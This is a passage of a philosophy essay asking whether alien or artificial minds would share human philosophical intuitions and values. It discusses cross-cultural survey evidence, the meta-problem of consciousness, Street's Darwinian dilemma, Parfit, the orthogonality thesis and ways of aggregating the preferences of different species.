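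*Registered Replication Report* (2024) covers 4,724 people in 19 regions. They were 1.86 times more likely to say that someone knew something in an ordinary case than in a Gettier case. The gap depended on which of three stories they read, so people seem to respond to details that have nothing to do with knowledge.

Such a case can also arise within a tradition, without any survey. In the eighth century the Indian Buddhist philosopher Dharmottara described cooks who have just lit a fire to roast meat. The fire isn't smoking yet, but the meat has attracted a cloud of insects. A distant observer mistakes the insects for smoke and correctly concludes that there is a fire. This example is better evidence of what other minds would come up with than a survey answer is, because no researcher chose the question for Dharmottara.

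### Trolley dilemmas in 42 countries

Responses to moral cases vary more. For a 2020 study, Edmond Awad and colleagues collected 70,000 responses to three dilemmas, in ten languages and 42 countries. In each dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one other person.

| How the one person dies | Average approval across countries |
|---|---|
| The trolley, switched to a side track, hits him | 81% |
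| The side track loops back, and his body stops the trolley | 72% |
| Someone pushes him off a footbridge into its path | 51% |

The order was the same across countries, but the level of approval varied considerably. People approved of sacrifice less in countries where it is hard to leave old friends and groups for new ones. Awad and colleagues suggest that refusing to sacrifice someone makes a person look like a trustworthy partner, and that this matters more where partners are hard to replace.

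The participants had chosen to visit a website about moral dilemmas, so the study can't show how people without internet access would answer. *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition* (Stich and Machery, 2021) lists a 2021 study that found high acceptance of sacrifice among a horticultural people in Nicaragua.

### Difference and robustness

The philosopher Joshua Knobe thinks the similarities between demographic groups' philosophical intuitions deserve more attention than the differences. His paper *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences* cites 30 studies, with 12,696 participants, in which a pattern found in one group also appeared in others. He mentions an innate basis as one possible explanation.

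His best evidence is that some of the patterns are so odd. In one experiment, a boy called Andy brings home a frog, knowing that it will upset his friend Janine or, in another version, make her happy, but not caring either way. Four-year-olds were more inclined to say that he upset her on purpose than that he made her happy on purpose, and adults show the same asymmetry in similar cases. Three-year-olds mostly couldn't grasp that Andy didn't care, so the asymmetry seems to appear as soon as children can understand the story.

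In another experiment, a mayor signs a contract that he expects to harm people. Someone has secretly swapped it for a different contract, which happens to harm people too. Americans tend to say that the mayor knew he would cause harm, but if both contracts help people, they tend to say that he didn't know he would help. A later study found the same effect in China and South Korea. Parents in all three countries are unlikely to have taught their children how to judge such cases.

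Stich and Machery accused Knobe of cherry-picking. They listed 100 studies that did report differences by culture, gender, age, personality or training. Excluding the three largest, these studies had more than 93,000 participants. Ten of them concerned the kind of asymmetry Knobe had discovered, the kind found in the frog story. Stich and Machery also noted that the failed replications he cited concerned only two papers. As far as they knew, nobody had tried to replicate the cross-cultural and developmental studies he relied on.

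As Knobe argues in reply in *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, the two lists are compatible. Suppose 80% of 10,000 people in one country say Paul doesn't know, and 78% of 10,000 people in another country agree. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 2,000 such surveys, so the study belongs on Stich and Machery's list. But most people in both countries gave the same answer, so it also belongs on Knobe's. Counting studies can't settle the dispute, because we need to know how large the differences are, and Stich and Machery's table doesn't include this.

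On the evidence so far, Knobe seems right about Gettier cases and several of the asymmetries, but moral judgements vary enough that his general claim is too strong. He suggests that the difference arises because parents talk to their children about morality and religion but hardly ever about Gettier cases.

### Philosophers as a separate group

Stich and Machery add that philosophers may be the people whose intuitions most often differ from everyone else's, and Knobe accepts this. Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman gave a Gettier case to 950 professors, 75 of them philosophers, and to 224 people without advanced degrees. The philosophers judged the case very differently from both the other professors and the public.

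Some philosophers also think that whether a person knows something depends on how much she would lose by being wrong. For example, she might know that the bank opens on Saturday if nothing much depends on it, but not if she will lose her house unless she deposits a cheque. A survey of 3,530 people in 19 countries found almost no sign that people judge knowledge this way.

If philosophers have unusual intuitions, part of human philosophy may come from the habits of a small profession. Weinberg and colleagues suspected that teachers train students to have the accepted intuitions, or that students with other intuitions drop the subject. An alien species might share our ordinary judgements about knowledge and still have no puzzle about whether high stakes affect what someone knows.

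But a puzzle needs more than one intuition. *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable* (Knobe, 2020) describes a stable tension that people feel between two opposite intuitions about the same issue. For example, when people imagine a universe in which earlier events fix everything that happens, those more inclined to check their first reactions are more likely to say that nobody there has free will. Researchers have found this among both Asian and Western participants, so people in different cultures may feel the same conflict even if they settle it differently.

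### What agreement among human beings can show

We can't tell from human agreement alone whether the judgement about Paul is a truth that other minds would also find or an illusion. Nearly everyone accepts that two and two make four, and we would expect other minds to accept it too. But nearly everyone also sees the moon as larger near the horizon, which is an illusion.

We can put this in numbers. Suppose an intuition has one of three sources, which we consider equally likely at first. It could be a truth that any reasoning mind would find, a quirk of the whole human species, or a product of one culture. Suppose that the chance of finding agreement across cultures is 90% for a truth, 90% for a quirk and 10% for a local product. If we then find agreement, the probabilities become

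- truth: 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1) = 47%
- quirk: 0.9 / 1.9 = 47%
- local product: 0.1 / 1.9 = 5%

Agreement between people has almost ruled out the explanation that the intuition comes from local culture. The intuition is still as likely to be a quirk of human psychology as it is to be true, and surveying every person on Earth would not change this.

Disagreement is more informative. If two groups understand a question the same way and still answer differently, at least one group's answer depends on its psychology or culture. But one group may be wrong, as people have been about the shape of the Earth. And groups that seem to disagree may only be using words differently, as the Bengali speakers perhaps were.

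To tell whether people agree because something is true or because of a quirk of human psychology, we have to look at what they agree about. Researchers asked one group whether some laws are secret from the people who must obey them, and another group whether there could be such laws. People were more willing to say that secret laws exist than that they are possible. The same held for other requirements on laws, and in all seven countries studied. Anything that exists is possible, so if both groups understood "possible" in the usual way, they can't all have been seeing the truth. The odd asymmetries in Knobe's evidence are similar. The harder it is to see why any reasoning mind would have to make a judgment, the more that judgment's presence in many cultures suggests a shared human mechanism.

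Knobe notes that an innate basis could count for or against an intuition. All humans might share a single concept, which their intuitions reveal, or the intuitions might be side effects of mechanisms that exist for some other purpose. Either way, an innate human concept would not by itself be a reason to expect the same concept in a mind with a different origin.

### Why people say that consciousness is hard to explain

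With consciousness, we can ask more directly where a puzzle comes from. The philosopher David Chalmers coined the term "the hard problem" for the question of why physical processes in the brain come with experience at all. Many people feel that even if scientists could explain exactly how a burned hand sends signals to the brain, how the brain pulls the hand away, and how the person comes to say "ouch", they would still not have explained why the burn hurts.

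In 2018 Chalmers drew attention to a second question, the meta-problem, which is why people think and say that consciousness is hard to explain. Saying so is behaviour that involves brain activity and movements of the mouth, so ordinary science should be able to explain it whatever the answer to the hard problem. Illusionists such as Keith Frankish expect that this explanation would leave nothing else to explain. Chalmers believes that consciousness is real, but agrees that a theory of it should fit with whatever makes us talk about it.

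Each proposed answer to the meta-problem implies something about which other minds would be puzzled.

| Why people find consciousness puzzling | Which minds should be puzzled |
|---|---|
| The brain keeps a simplified description of its own attention, which leaves out the mechanism (Michael Graziano) | Any mind that describes itself in a similarly simplified way |
| We think about experiences from the inside and about brains from the outside, and nothing links the two ways of thinking | Any mind with two such separate ways of thinking, even if both are accurate |
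| People are natural dualists, who see minds as separate from bodies (Iris Berent gives this a large part) | Human beings, and any species with the same habit |
| Certain religions and philosophers taught people to separate mind from matter | Only people in those traditions, and species with a similar history |
| Experience really is something beyond the physical, and we notice this | Any conscious mind that reflects on its experience |

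The row about religion and philosophy is the easiest to test with surveys, because it implies that many humans should not be puzzled. The evidence is mixed. In six studies, Sara Gottlieb and Tania Lombrozo (2018) found that people were more likely to think science could never fully explain a mental phenomenon if they knew it by looking inward, as with empathy, but also if it seemed to make humans special, as appreciating music does. This second reason differs from Chalmers's worry, which applies to having a headache as much as to hearing a symphony.

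Rodrigo Díaz (2021) asked more directly whether people think consciousness poses a hard problem, and concluded that the intuition is not widespread. In an earlier study, Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery described a simple robot that could sort coloured boxes. Ordinary people tended to say that it saw red but did not feel pain, while philosophers tended to deny both. Philosophers group seeing red with feeling pain because there is something it is like to do either. If most people don't group them this way, they may lack the concept that the hard problem is about.

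In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 62% accepted or leaned towards the view that there is a hard problem of consciousness, and about 30% rejected it or leaned against it.

These results count against the idea that every conscious mind finds its own experience mysterious without prompting, but they don't show that the puzzle is merely cultural. Most people have never thought about Gettier cases either, but they tend to see the difficulty when a researcher describes one. In a better survey, researchers would carefully explain the hard problem to people in many cultures, including some with no tradition of separating mind from body, and then ask whether anything still seemed unexplained.

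### Bakker's aliens

The novelist and philosopher R. Scott Bakker offers an answer to the meta-problem that covers other evolved species. In "On Alien Philosophy" (2017), he argues roughly as follows:

1. Brains use a lot of energy, so evolution favours cheap ways of solving problems.
2. An animal can watch a predator with its eyes and ears and from several positions. Its brain cannot watch its own billions of cells in this way, and a detailed record of what they were doing would cost more than it was worth.
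3. The animal therefore predicts itself and its companions with shortcuts, such as the idea that someone wants food or has decided to leave. These work without any information about what is happening in the brain.
4. Nothing warns the animal that this information is missing. As Conscious Entities summarises Bakker's theory, we seem to ourselves to be fully informed, so we take the glitches in our shortcuts for real features of ourselves.
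5. When a species begins to ask general questions about itself, it applies the shortcuts to problems they did not evolve to solve. A choice whose causes are invisible then looks like a choice without causes.
6. Once science describes the same creatures as mechanisms, they cannot fit the two pictures together, and they call this a deep problem.

Bakker concludes that aliens whose brains evolved under similar limits would puzzle over consciousness, meaning and free will much as we do.

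The steps about limited resources are convincing, because any evolved brain has to work within limits. The step from poor self-knowledge to the same puzzles is less convincing, because two species could be equally ignorant of themselves but use different shortcuts. An octopus has most of its neurons in its arms, and if its descendants became philosophers, they might worry less about whether they choose freely than about whether each of them is one mind or several. Human traditions already differ in which puzzles they emphasise. Classical Buddhist philosophers wrote a great deal about whether there is a self, but scholars still disagree about whether these philosophers had a problem of free will at all.

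### McGinn's universal curriculum

McGinn thinks that life on a planet of gas or liquid might produce a very different science, because there would be no solid objects to study. But he expects its philosophy to be much like ours. Aliens there would also ask whether there is a world outside the mind, how mind and body are related, whether anyone is free, and whether ethics is objective, because he thinks these questions are about all possible worlds. If free will is compatible with determinism on Earth, for example, it must be compatible with determinism on every other planet.

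The weakness of this argument is that a question can have the same answer everywhere without anyone asking it. The trillionth digit of pi is the same on every planet, but no curriculum covers it. McGinn accepts this when he writes that "Philosophical interests may vary, but not philosophical problems and truths," but a curriculum depends on interests. His argument gives us a reason to think that aliens who asked our questions would be looking for the same answers, but much less reason to think that they would ask them.

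McGinn's best-known earlier work gives another reason to doubt the prediction. In 1989 he argued that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, but that human minds are not built to understand it, just as a dog's mind is not built to understand physics. A differently built mind might understand it easily and treat the relation between mind and body as elementary science.

### How to tell the two explanations apart

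Bakker and McGinn could both cite the same alien philosophy syllabus as support for their views. Bakker attributes the puzzles about the mind to missing information, so a mind that had the information should not have them. McGinn thinks they result from the subject itself, so self-knowledge should make no difference to whether the puzzles exist.

| Kind of mind | Bakker expects | McGinn expects |
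|---|---|---|
| Evolved, with poor self-knowledge and shortcuts like ours | our puzzles | our puzzles |
| Evolved, with poor self-knowledge and different shortcuts | different puzzles | our puzzles |
| Able to inspect its own workings in detail | few puzzles about itself | our puzzles |

We would therefore learn little from finding another species like ourselves. We would learn the most from a philosophically curious mind that could trace each of its decisions and reports back to their causes. No known animal can do this, but a machine might be able to. It would have to develop without human writing, because otherwise it might only repeat our puzzles. Its builders could make several versions that differed only in how much of their own processing they could inspect. If the versions with more access were less puzzled, this would support Bakker's view.

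If the mind with the best access never mentioned consciousness or free will, McGinn could still say that it wasn't interested in them. The researchers would then need to explain the human puzzles to it and see how it responded. If it recognised an open question, or one it had already answered, that would favour McGinn. If it showed us which missing information had led us to ask, Bakker would have the better explanation.

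## Whether reflection would lead different minds to the same values

A species could share all our philosophical puzzles and still have very different values. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin doubted that every social animal that became as intelligent as humans would acquire the same moral sense. If people lived in exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. He still expected an intelligent bee to have a conscience, though it would feel guilt about different things than we do, because its lasting social instincts would sometimes conflict with its passing impulses.

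According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, the religious writer Frances Power Cobbe rebuked Darwin for presenting the brutality of bees as moral. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected because he felt sure that a superior bee "would aspire to a milder solution of the population question". Darwin was unconvinced, because many human societies had dealt with the same problem by killing infant girls. Darwin had described an intelligent bee's initial values, and Sidgwick was predicting how reflection would change them.

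### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Sidgwick's prediction makes most sense if there are moral truths for the bee to find. Realists about value believe that some things are good or bad whatever anyone values, now or after reflection. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that realists cannot explain how evolved creatures would come to know such truths:

1. Natural selection strongly influenced human values. Nearly everyone thinks we have reason to stay alive, care for our children and return favours, and chimpanzees seem to feel a pull towards the same things. Ancestors who felt the opposite would have left few descendants.
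2. Realists must either deny or accept that this influence is connected with moral truth.
3. Suppose they deny it. Our values are then like a boat that drifts with the wind and tides while its crew hopes to reach Bermuda. It would be an enormous coincidence if most of them were right.
4. Reflection cannot correct the course, because we can only test some of our values against others, and evolution has influenced them all.
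5. Suppose realists accept a connection instead. They then have to claim that recognising moral truths helped our ancestors survive and reproduce.
6. This is a scientific hypothesis, and a simpler one explains more. Parents who felt they should care for their children did so, and therefore left more descendants, whether or not the feeling was correct. The simpler hypothesis also explains tendencies that many people now reject, such as favouring one's own group over outsiders.
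7. Realists are therefore left with either scepticism or a poor scientific explanation. Street concludes that what is valuable depends on the attitudes of those who do the valuing.

Street offers the argument conditionally, since the evolutionary history is partly speculation. Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't settle whether different minds would reach the same values. Bees that reasoned perfectly might keep their bee values without making any mistake. But intelligent species might end up with the same values because natural selection favoured those values everywhere. If realism is true, there may be moral truths that no species ever discovers.

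### An ideally coherent Caligula

In a 2009 paper, Street considers a character she takes from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, an "ideally coherent" version of the Roman emperor Caligula. This Caligula wants above all to make other people suffer. He knows all the relevant facts, makes no errors of logic, and has no other values that conflict with his cruelty. He can also rank outcomes by how much suffering they contain, which would make his preferences transitive, so no money pump would work on him.

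Street accepts that this Caligula has reason to torture people. She thinks the conclusion sounds worse than it is because we tend to imagine a cruel human being. A real emperor would also want affection, admiration or safety, and reflecting on those wants might lead him to change. Once we remove everything that could conflict with his cruelty, he seems more like an alien than a person. We could still condemn him and try to stop him, but we could not show him that he was mistaken by his own standards.

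The example shows that consistency and knowledge of the facts do not guarantee humane values, unless moral truths are among those facts. It does not settle whether any such creature exists.

### Parfit's hope of convergence

Derek Parfit, a realist, thought that Caligula would be making a mistake. In *On What Matters* (2011), he claimed that nearly everyone would have similar beliefs about what matters if they knew all the other relevant facts, used the same normative concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments, and were free from distorting influences. He admitted that if we had good reason to expect deep disagreement even under these conditions, we would have to doubt that anyone can recognise truths about what matters.

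Parfit supported the hope that moral views would converge by arguing that the best versions of three rival theories lead to the same principles. The theories were Kant's, contractualism (which looks for principles that nobody could reasonably reject) and rule consequentialism (which looks for the rules with the best results). If he was right, some apparently deep disagreements would disappear with further work. But human beings developed all three theories, so their agreement is weak evidence of what minds with a different psychology would conclude.

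Parfit's claim that people would agree under ideal conditions is also hard to test. People in different countries disagree about trolley dilemmas, but this doesn't refute the claim, because they haven't reflected under those conditions. If Caligula still disagreed after unlimited reflection, Parfit could say that Caligula's love of cruelty had distorted his judgement. To test the claim, we would need a way to recognise distortions without relying on the conclusions they lead to.

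### Could evolved minds track moral truths?

Other realists compare ethics with mathematics. Natural selection gave our ancestors a rough ability to count and reason, and their descendants used it to prove theorems that would not have helped those ancestors survive. The ability to think about reasons might likewise have evolved for practical purposes and then led people to moral truths. Parfit suggested that natural selection favoured our ability to respond to reasons much as it favoured the giraffe's long neck.

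When someone sees three lions enter a cave and two leave, concluding that one is still inside makes her safer because one is still there. A parent who believes she should look after her children, however, will probably leave more descendants whether or not the belief is true, so we can explain why the moral belief was useful without mentioning a moral fact.

Artiga's *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (2015) argues that the three main objections to such a tracking relation fail, so realists can resist Street's dilemma. Another common reply, found in *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), is that her argument would also refute realism about reasons for belief, and few people accept that what we have reason to believe depends on our attitudes. This reply gives a reason to doubt Street's argument, but it doesn't explain how anyone could detect moral truths.

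Realists have a better case with moral beliefs that natural selection would not obviously favour. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued in 2012 that one such belief is that each person's good matters equally. Concern for distant strangers doesn't help anyone leave more descendants, so perhaps people reached the principle by reasoning. Street could answer that people started with evolved sympathy for family and friends and extended it when they found no good reason to stop there. A mind that began without sympathy would be a better test. If it still arrived at impartial concern, de Lazari-Radek and Singer would have the more convincing explanation.

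### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis in 2012, while writing about machines much more intelligent than people. The thesis is that a mind could combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal. A final goal is something a mind wants for its own sake, and intelligence here means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. There are exceptions. For example, a very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that wanted above all to be unintelligent would not stay intelligent for long.

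Chess programs illustrate why the thesis is plausible. A program that is good at finding winning moves could use the same search to find losing ones.

The thesis is compatible with moral realism. Suppose it is objectively true that cruelty is wrong. A brilliant planner might never consider whether cruelty is wrong, or might get the answer wrong because skill at planning doesn't help with it. It might also know the answer and not care, as someone can know the rules of etiquette and ignore them. Even if morality binds all rational beings, as Kant claimed, some of them may not comply. The thesis conflicts only with the stronger claim that every sufficiently intelligent mind would discover the moral truth and act on it.

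The claim that minds with every possible goal could exist in principle does not show which values are likely. That depends on the processes that produce minds. A pack of cards can be in any order, but new packs nearly always come in the same one. Similarly, evolution might nearly always produce minds that care about their young, even if minds with other goals are possible.

### How much depended on our ancestry

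In *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that many accidents shaped human values. One of their examples is that people wince when they see someone drop a rock on a toe. Our ancestors needed to predict one another, and the easiest way was to use their own brains as models of other people's. The imagined pain was never fully separate from their own feelings, so predicting another person's pain was itself unpleasant. An AI that learned to predict people without starting from a humanlike brain could not take this shortcut.

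Evolved aliens might never develop a general feeling of kindness. If they were good at mathematics before they began living in large groups, they might have evolved precise instincts about relatives, caring more for one who shared 50% of their ancestry than for one who shared 12.5%. They might then cooperate with everyone else only by explicit agreement.

Yudkowsky and Soares think culture made a difference too. They think the Christian belief that God made all human beings played an important part in ending most slavery, and that Christianity spread partly because this belief gave its followers a reason to send missionaries abroad. In their view, a species with a different history might never have decided that everyone matters. Yudkowsky and Soares would be saddened but not shocked if only 1% of alien species, to use an illustrative figure, cared about outsiders.

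Yudkowsky and Soares's account of empathy is plausible, though they call it oversimplified. Their cultural argument is weaker. The Chinese philosopher Mozi argued for impartial concern in the fifth century BC, and Buddhists also taught goodwill towards all living things long before Christianity. People therefore reached similar ideas by more than one route. But Mozi and the Buddhists had human brains, and their agreement may depend on the same accident of empathy. Still, the fact that people reached a value by an unlikely route does not rule out other routes. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and expect universal kindness to be more common among evolved aliens than among AIs trained on artificial tasks and human text.

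### Norms that pay

Minds with nothing like human sympathy might still converge on some rules because following them is useful. Suppose two creatures meet, and after each meeting they have a probability δ of meeting again. At each meeting, each can help the other. A creature loses *c* by helping and gains *b* when helped. Each will permanently stop helping if the other ever fails to help.

A creature that always helps gains *b* − *c* at every meeting, which comes to (*b* − *c*)/(1 − δ) on average. One that accepts help but gives none gains *b* once and nothing afterwards. Helping therefore pays at least as well when

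(*b* − *c*)/(1 − δ) ≥ *b*, which simplifies to δ*b* ≥ *c*.

If helping takes 1 unit of benefit from the helper and gives 3 to the recipient, the creatures do at least as well by helping as by refusing whenever the chance of another meeting is a third or more. The calculation doesn't depend on what they want the benefits for. A species that cared only about music and one that cared only about gardens could both have reason to keep promises and punish theft. Their final values would still differ, and each might drop a rule that stopped being useful.

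The same formula applies when power is very unequal. Suppose a strong creature loses 1 by helping a weak one and gains only 0.5 when the weak one helps it. Then δ*b* cannot reach *c*, even if the two are certain to keep meeting forever. The weak creature might increase *b* if it could threaten harm, but a sufficiently weak one cannot. In 1751, David Hume imagined a similar case, in which rational creatures were too weak to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that the rules of justice would not apply to them.

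Cooperation therefore gives us some reason to expect fairness among creatures that need one another. If the stronger side needs nothing from the weaker one, whether it treats the weaker side kindly depends on its values.

### Wei Dai's six possibilities

Metaethics is the study of what moral claims are about and whether any of them are true. Wei Dai, in *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, describes six possibilities, leaving aside compromises, even between minds that never meet. Dai, a computer engineer, finds all of them plausible. They have different implications for reflection:

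| Possibility | Likely result of reflection |
|---|---|
| There are facts about what everyone should value, and advanced species tend to discover and follow them | Most minds have similar values |
| There are such facts, but only part of each mind responds to them | Most minds share some values and keep others of their own |
| There are no such facts, but there are correct ways to turn drives, emotions and circular preferences into consistent ones | Each mind has a correct result, which may differ from another's |
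| There are no correct ways, but each individual's reflection settles on one result | Each individual has its own stable values |
| Reflection depends on accidents, such as a cup of coffee or the order in which one hears the arguments | One individual could end up with any of several sets of values |
| There are no facts even about what is rational | Nothing settles which way of reflecting is correct |

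The money-pump argument doesn't show which preference an agent should give up to break a cycle. A correct rule for making preferences consistent would, but nobody has found one that all philosophers accept.

One reader pointed out that intelligent beings might also share preferences because they evolved in similar ways, so meeting many species with the same values would not show that the first possibility was right.

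### Idealising one person

Reflection might not lead even one person to a single set of values. Joe Carlsmith discusses the view that a person should value whatever an idealised version of her would value. He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of reflected light, but cannot explain their appeal to the ordinary Carlsmith, who would be happier with a world of puppies. The idealised version may be wiser than he is, or it may have become alien to him.

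The order in which someone considers her beliefs can also affect the result. Suppose a person is inclined to accept three claims:

- (P) It is acceptable to use pigs in painful medical experiments.
- (H) It is wrong to use human beings with the same mental abilities in this way.
- (M) Whether such an experiment is acceptable depends only on the subject's mental abilities.

A person might be drawn to three claims: experiments on pigs are permissible, the same experiments on humans with similar mental capacities are not, and species doesn't matter in itself. Any two of these are consistent, but all three together are not. If she considers them one at a time and accepts each unless it conflicts with what she has already accepted, she will reject whichever comes last. Depending on the order, she could end up opposing experiments on pigs, allowing experiments on some humans, or deciding that species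 matters in itself, even if she has all the information and never contradicts herself.

Someone reflecting on her values could use a better procedure that lets her go back and reconsider, but she would still need a way to choose among the better procedures. The facts alone don't determine how much weight she should give to a simple principle when it conflicts with a strong intuition. She could rely on her present preferences, but they may conflict or be mistaken. She could rely on her idealised preferences only if she already knew how to idealise them, which is like choosing a voting system by holding a vote under the best voting system. Carlsmith concludes that people partly create their values by deciding how to reflect, rather than simply discovering them.

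He accepts that different procedures for reflection may lead to many of the same values. Few idealised versions of him, for example, would want to eat as many bricks as possible. Reflection might therefore rule out many values without picking out one set. But if a person's reflection can lead to different sets of values, it is unclear what it means for humans and intelligent bees to converge, because they might agree under one procedure and disagree under another. The case for convergence would be much stronger if they agreed under nearly all procedures.

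### Extending concepts to new cases

In his essay on human-like philosophy, Carlsmith contrasts ethics with science and mathematics, partly on the basis of how people extend concepts. We learn words such as "honest" from familiar cases, then have to apply them to unfamiliar ones. He thinks that in ethics there may be no objectively correct way to do this, only a human one.

To show how close two concepts can be, he imagines "schmonesty", a concept very similar to honesty, and "schmilosophy", a slightly different way of extending it. An AI that used both might behave honestly in every case that mattered in practice and differ from us only in unusual ones.

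Suppose a doctor can predict exactly how a patient will respond to anything he tells her. She will refuse an operation if he lists the risks first and agree to it if he lists the benefits first. Everything he says will be true either way. A human philosopher might decide that an honest doctor must not choose the order to get the answer he wants. A schmonest philosopher might see nothing wrong, because the patient believes nothing false. The two philosophers would never have noticed this difference in ordinary conversation, where nobody can predict a listener so well. Carlsmith points out that it can be hard to tell whether two such philosophers started with different concepts or extended the same concept differently.

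But mathematical concepts have close alternatives too. We can say two collections are the same size if we can pair off their members. We can also say a collection is larger than any part of it that leaves something out. These ideas agree for finite collections but conflict for infinite ones. We can pair off the whole numbers with the even numbers, matching 1 with 2, 2 with 4, and so on, though the even numbers are only some of the whole numbers. Mathematicians mostly adopted pairing, but an alien might have chosen otherwise.

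Mathematical concepts, then, can be extended in more than one way. But mathematicians can study both ideas of size, and anyone who understands the definitions can check what follows from each. Scientists can often use experiments to decide between extensions. For example, Newton's formula for momentum works well at ordinary speeds, but experiments in particle accelerators show that it fails near the speed of light. In ethics, the doctor has to choose what to mention first, and no experiment will show whether his choice was honest. This difference supports Carlsmith's suggestion, but it shows only that ethics lacks these ways of reaching agreement, not that other minds would extend honesty differently.

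The methods that work in science may not work in ethics. Scientists have reason to prefer simple theories because such theories have often made good predictions, but this is no reason to expect correct values to be simple. A discussion published by Forethought raises the same worry, that the right way to reason may be different where nobody can verify the answers.

In a reply to Carlsmith, Wei Dai argues that people disagree so much, even within one tradition, that much of human philosophy and many of its methods must be wrong. Someone who wanted an AI to do human-like philosophy would then have to impose one tradition on everybody or reproduce the whole range, and Dai finds neither attractive. Dai also thinks we lack a good explicit understanding of what philosophy is. *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* describes Dai's largely unsuccessful attempts to work out how philosophers make progress.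 One reader suggested that there may be no right way to do philosophy, just as there may be no right preferences, and Dai accepted that this was possible.

Dai's criticism is a serious problem for the idea of a single human method. When a simple principle conflicts with a strong intuition, some philosophers almost always keep the principle and others almost always reject it. An alien philosopher might therefore reason much like some of us and very differently from others.

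## Reasoning about the values of minds no one has observed

To take an unknown mind's values into account, a theorist has to represent them, usually with a utility function. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) assumes that every civilisation that might cooperate with ours from a distant part of the universe can be represented this way, and calls the assumption mostly uncontroversial. But a utility function requires complete and transitive preferences. If a mind lacks them, the theorist may leave it out of the calculation or invent preferences for it.

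### A compromise between two species

Suppose one species cares about gardens, another cares about music, and they have to agree on how to use an island. We can measure how much each likes the possible uses with lotteries, as with the traveller's cities:

| Use of the island | Gardeners | Musicians | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Garden with a bandstand | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Concert hall | 0 | 1 | 1 |

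If both species count equally, the bandstand wins. It still wins if the gardeners have between about 36% and 67% of the total weight. Above that range the garden wins, and below it the concert hall does.

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that a compromise must be a weighted sum like this one if it meets three conditions:

- Each species' preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which include completeness and transitivity.
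- The ranking that the compromise produces satisfies the same axioms.
- If every species likes one lottery at least as much as another, the compromise ranks it at least as high.

There are then weights λ₁, …, λₙ, none of them negative, such that the compromise ranks lotteries by the expected value of

λ₁u₁ + … + λₙuₙ.

The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. The musicians could multiply all their numbers by 100 without changing any of their preferences, and the concert hall would win. Oesterheld points out that setting everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1 works badly for anyone whose favourite outcome is almost never attainable, because nearly every decision would go to somebody else. He prefers weights that give everyone the same gain from compromising, though he leaves open how to measure that gain.

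### A species whose preferences run in a circle

We can add a species of nomads who prefer the garden to the bandstand, the bandstand to the concert hall, and the concert hall to the garden. As with the traveller's cities, no three numbers can represent these preferences, so Harsanyi's sum has no term for the nomads. Leaving them out would give their preferences no weight, however strong they are.

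We could instead ignore one of their preferences, which leaves a ranking, and give their options 1, 0.5 and 0. But the preference we ignore then decides what happens to the island:

| Preference we ignore | Garden | Bandstand | Concert hall | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concert hall over garden | 2 | 1.8 | 1 | garden |
| Garden over bandstand | 1 | 2.3 | 1.5 | bandstand |
| Bandstand over concert hall | 1.5 | 1.3 | 2 | concert hall |

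Someone who assumed transitivity for convenience could reach any of these results and believe that the nomads' values had led to it.

A better method gives a number to each pair of options instead of each option. Peter Fishburn worked out a theory of this kind in the 1980s. For the gardeners and the musicians, the number for a pair is just the difference between the two utilities. Together, they favour the bandstand over each alternative by 0.3, and are evenly split between the garden and the concert hall. If each of the nomads' preferences has strength *k*, the totals are:

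- garden over bandstand: *k* − 0.3
- bandstand over concert hall: *k* + 0.3
- concert hall over garden: *k*

If *k* is less than 0.3, the bandstand beats both alternatives, so we can count the nomads and still get a clear answer. If *k* is more than 0.3, the compromise also produces a cyclic ranking, but some lottery is still at least as good as everything else. When *k* is 1, that lottery gives the garden a 13/30 chance, the bandstand 10/30 and the concert hall 7/30.

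This method needs much more information, including a number for every pair of options. Anyone who acted on a cyclic compromise might also be vulnerable to a money pump. But a cycle matters less when every option in it is better than what the agent already has. If the nomads prefer all three uses to bare rock, we can do them a favour by building any of the three.

### When preferences only have gaps

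Suppose instead that the nomads prefer both the garden and the bandstand to the concert hall, but cannot compare the garden with the bandstand. We can represent this with a set of utility functions, and take the nomads to prefer one option to another only when every function in the set agrees. Two functions are enough here:

| | Garden | Bandstand | Concert hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u* | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
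| *v* | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |

If we add *u* to the other species' utilities, the garden wins with 2, against 1.9 for the bandstand and 1 for the concert hall. If we add *v*, the bandstand wins with 2.3, against 1.6 for the garden and 1 for the concert hall. If the nomads count for half as much as the others, the bandstand beats the garden with both functions, by 1.6 to 1.5 with *u* and by 1.8 to 1.3 with *v*, so the gap no longer affects the choice.

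Gaps in preferences may therefore leave several candidates instead of one best option, but they can't create a cycle. The case against gaps is also much weaker than the case against cycles, so a set of utility functions is a safer starting point for modelling an unfamiliar mind than a single function.

A theorist who doesn't know how a species ranks its options might write down several possible utility functions, give each a probability, and take an average. That would be a mistake if the species doesn't rank some of those options against each other at all, because no single function in the set would then be correct.

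### Telling values from errors

So far we have assumed that we know what each species prefers. The usual evidence is behaviour, but behaviour depends on both what a mind wants and how well it pursues it. If the nomads keep moving from the garden to the concert hall to the bandstand and back, they may have cyclic preferences, be making mistakes, or enjoy moving.

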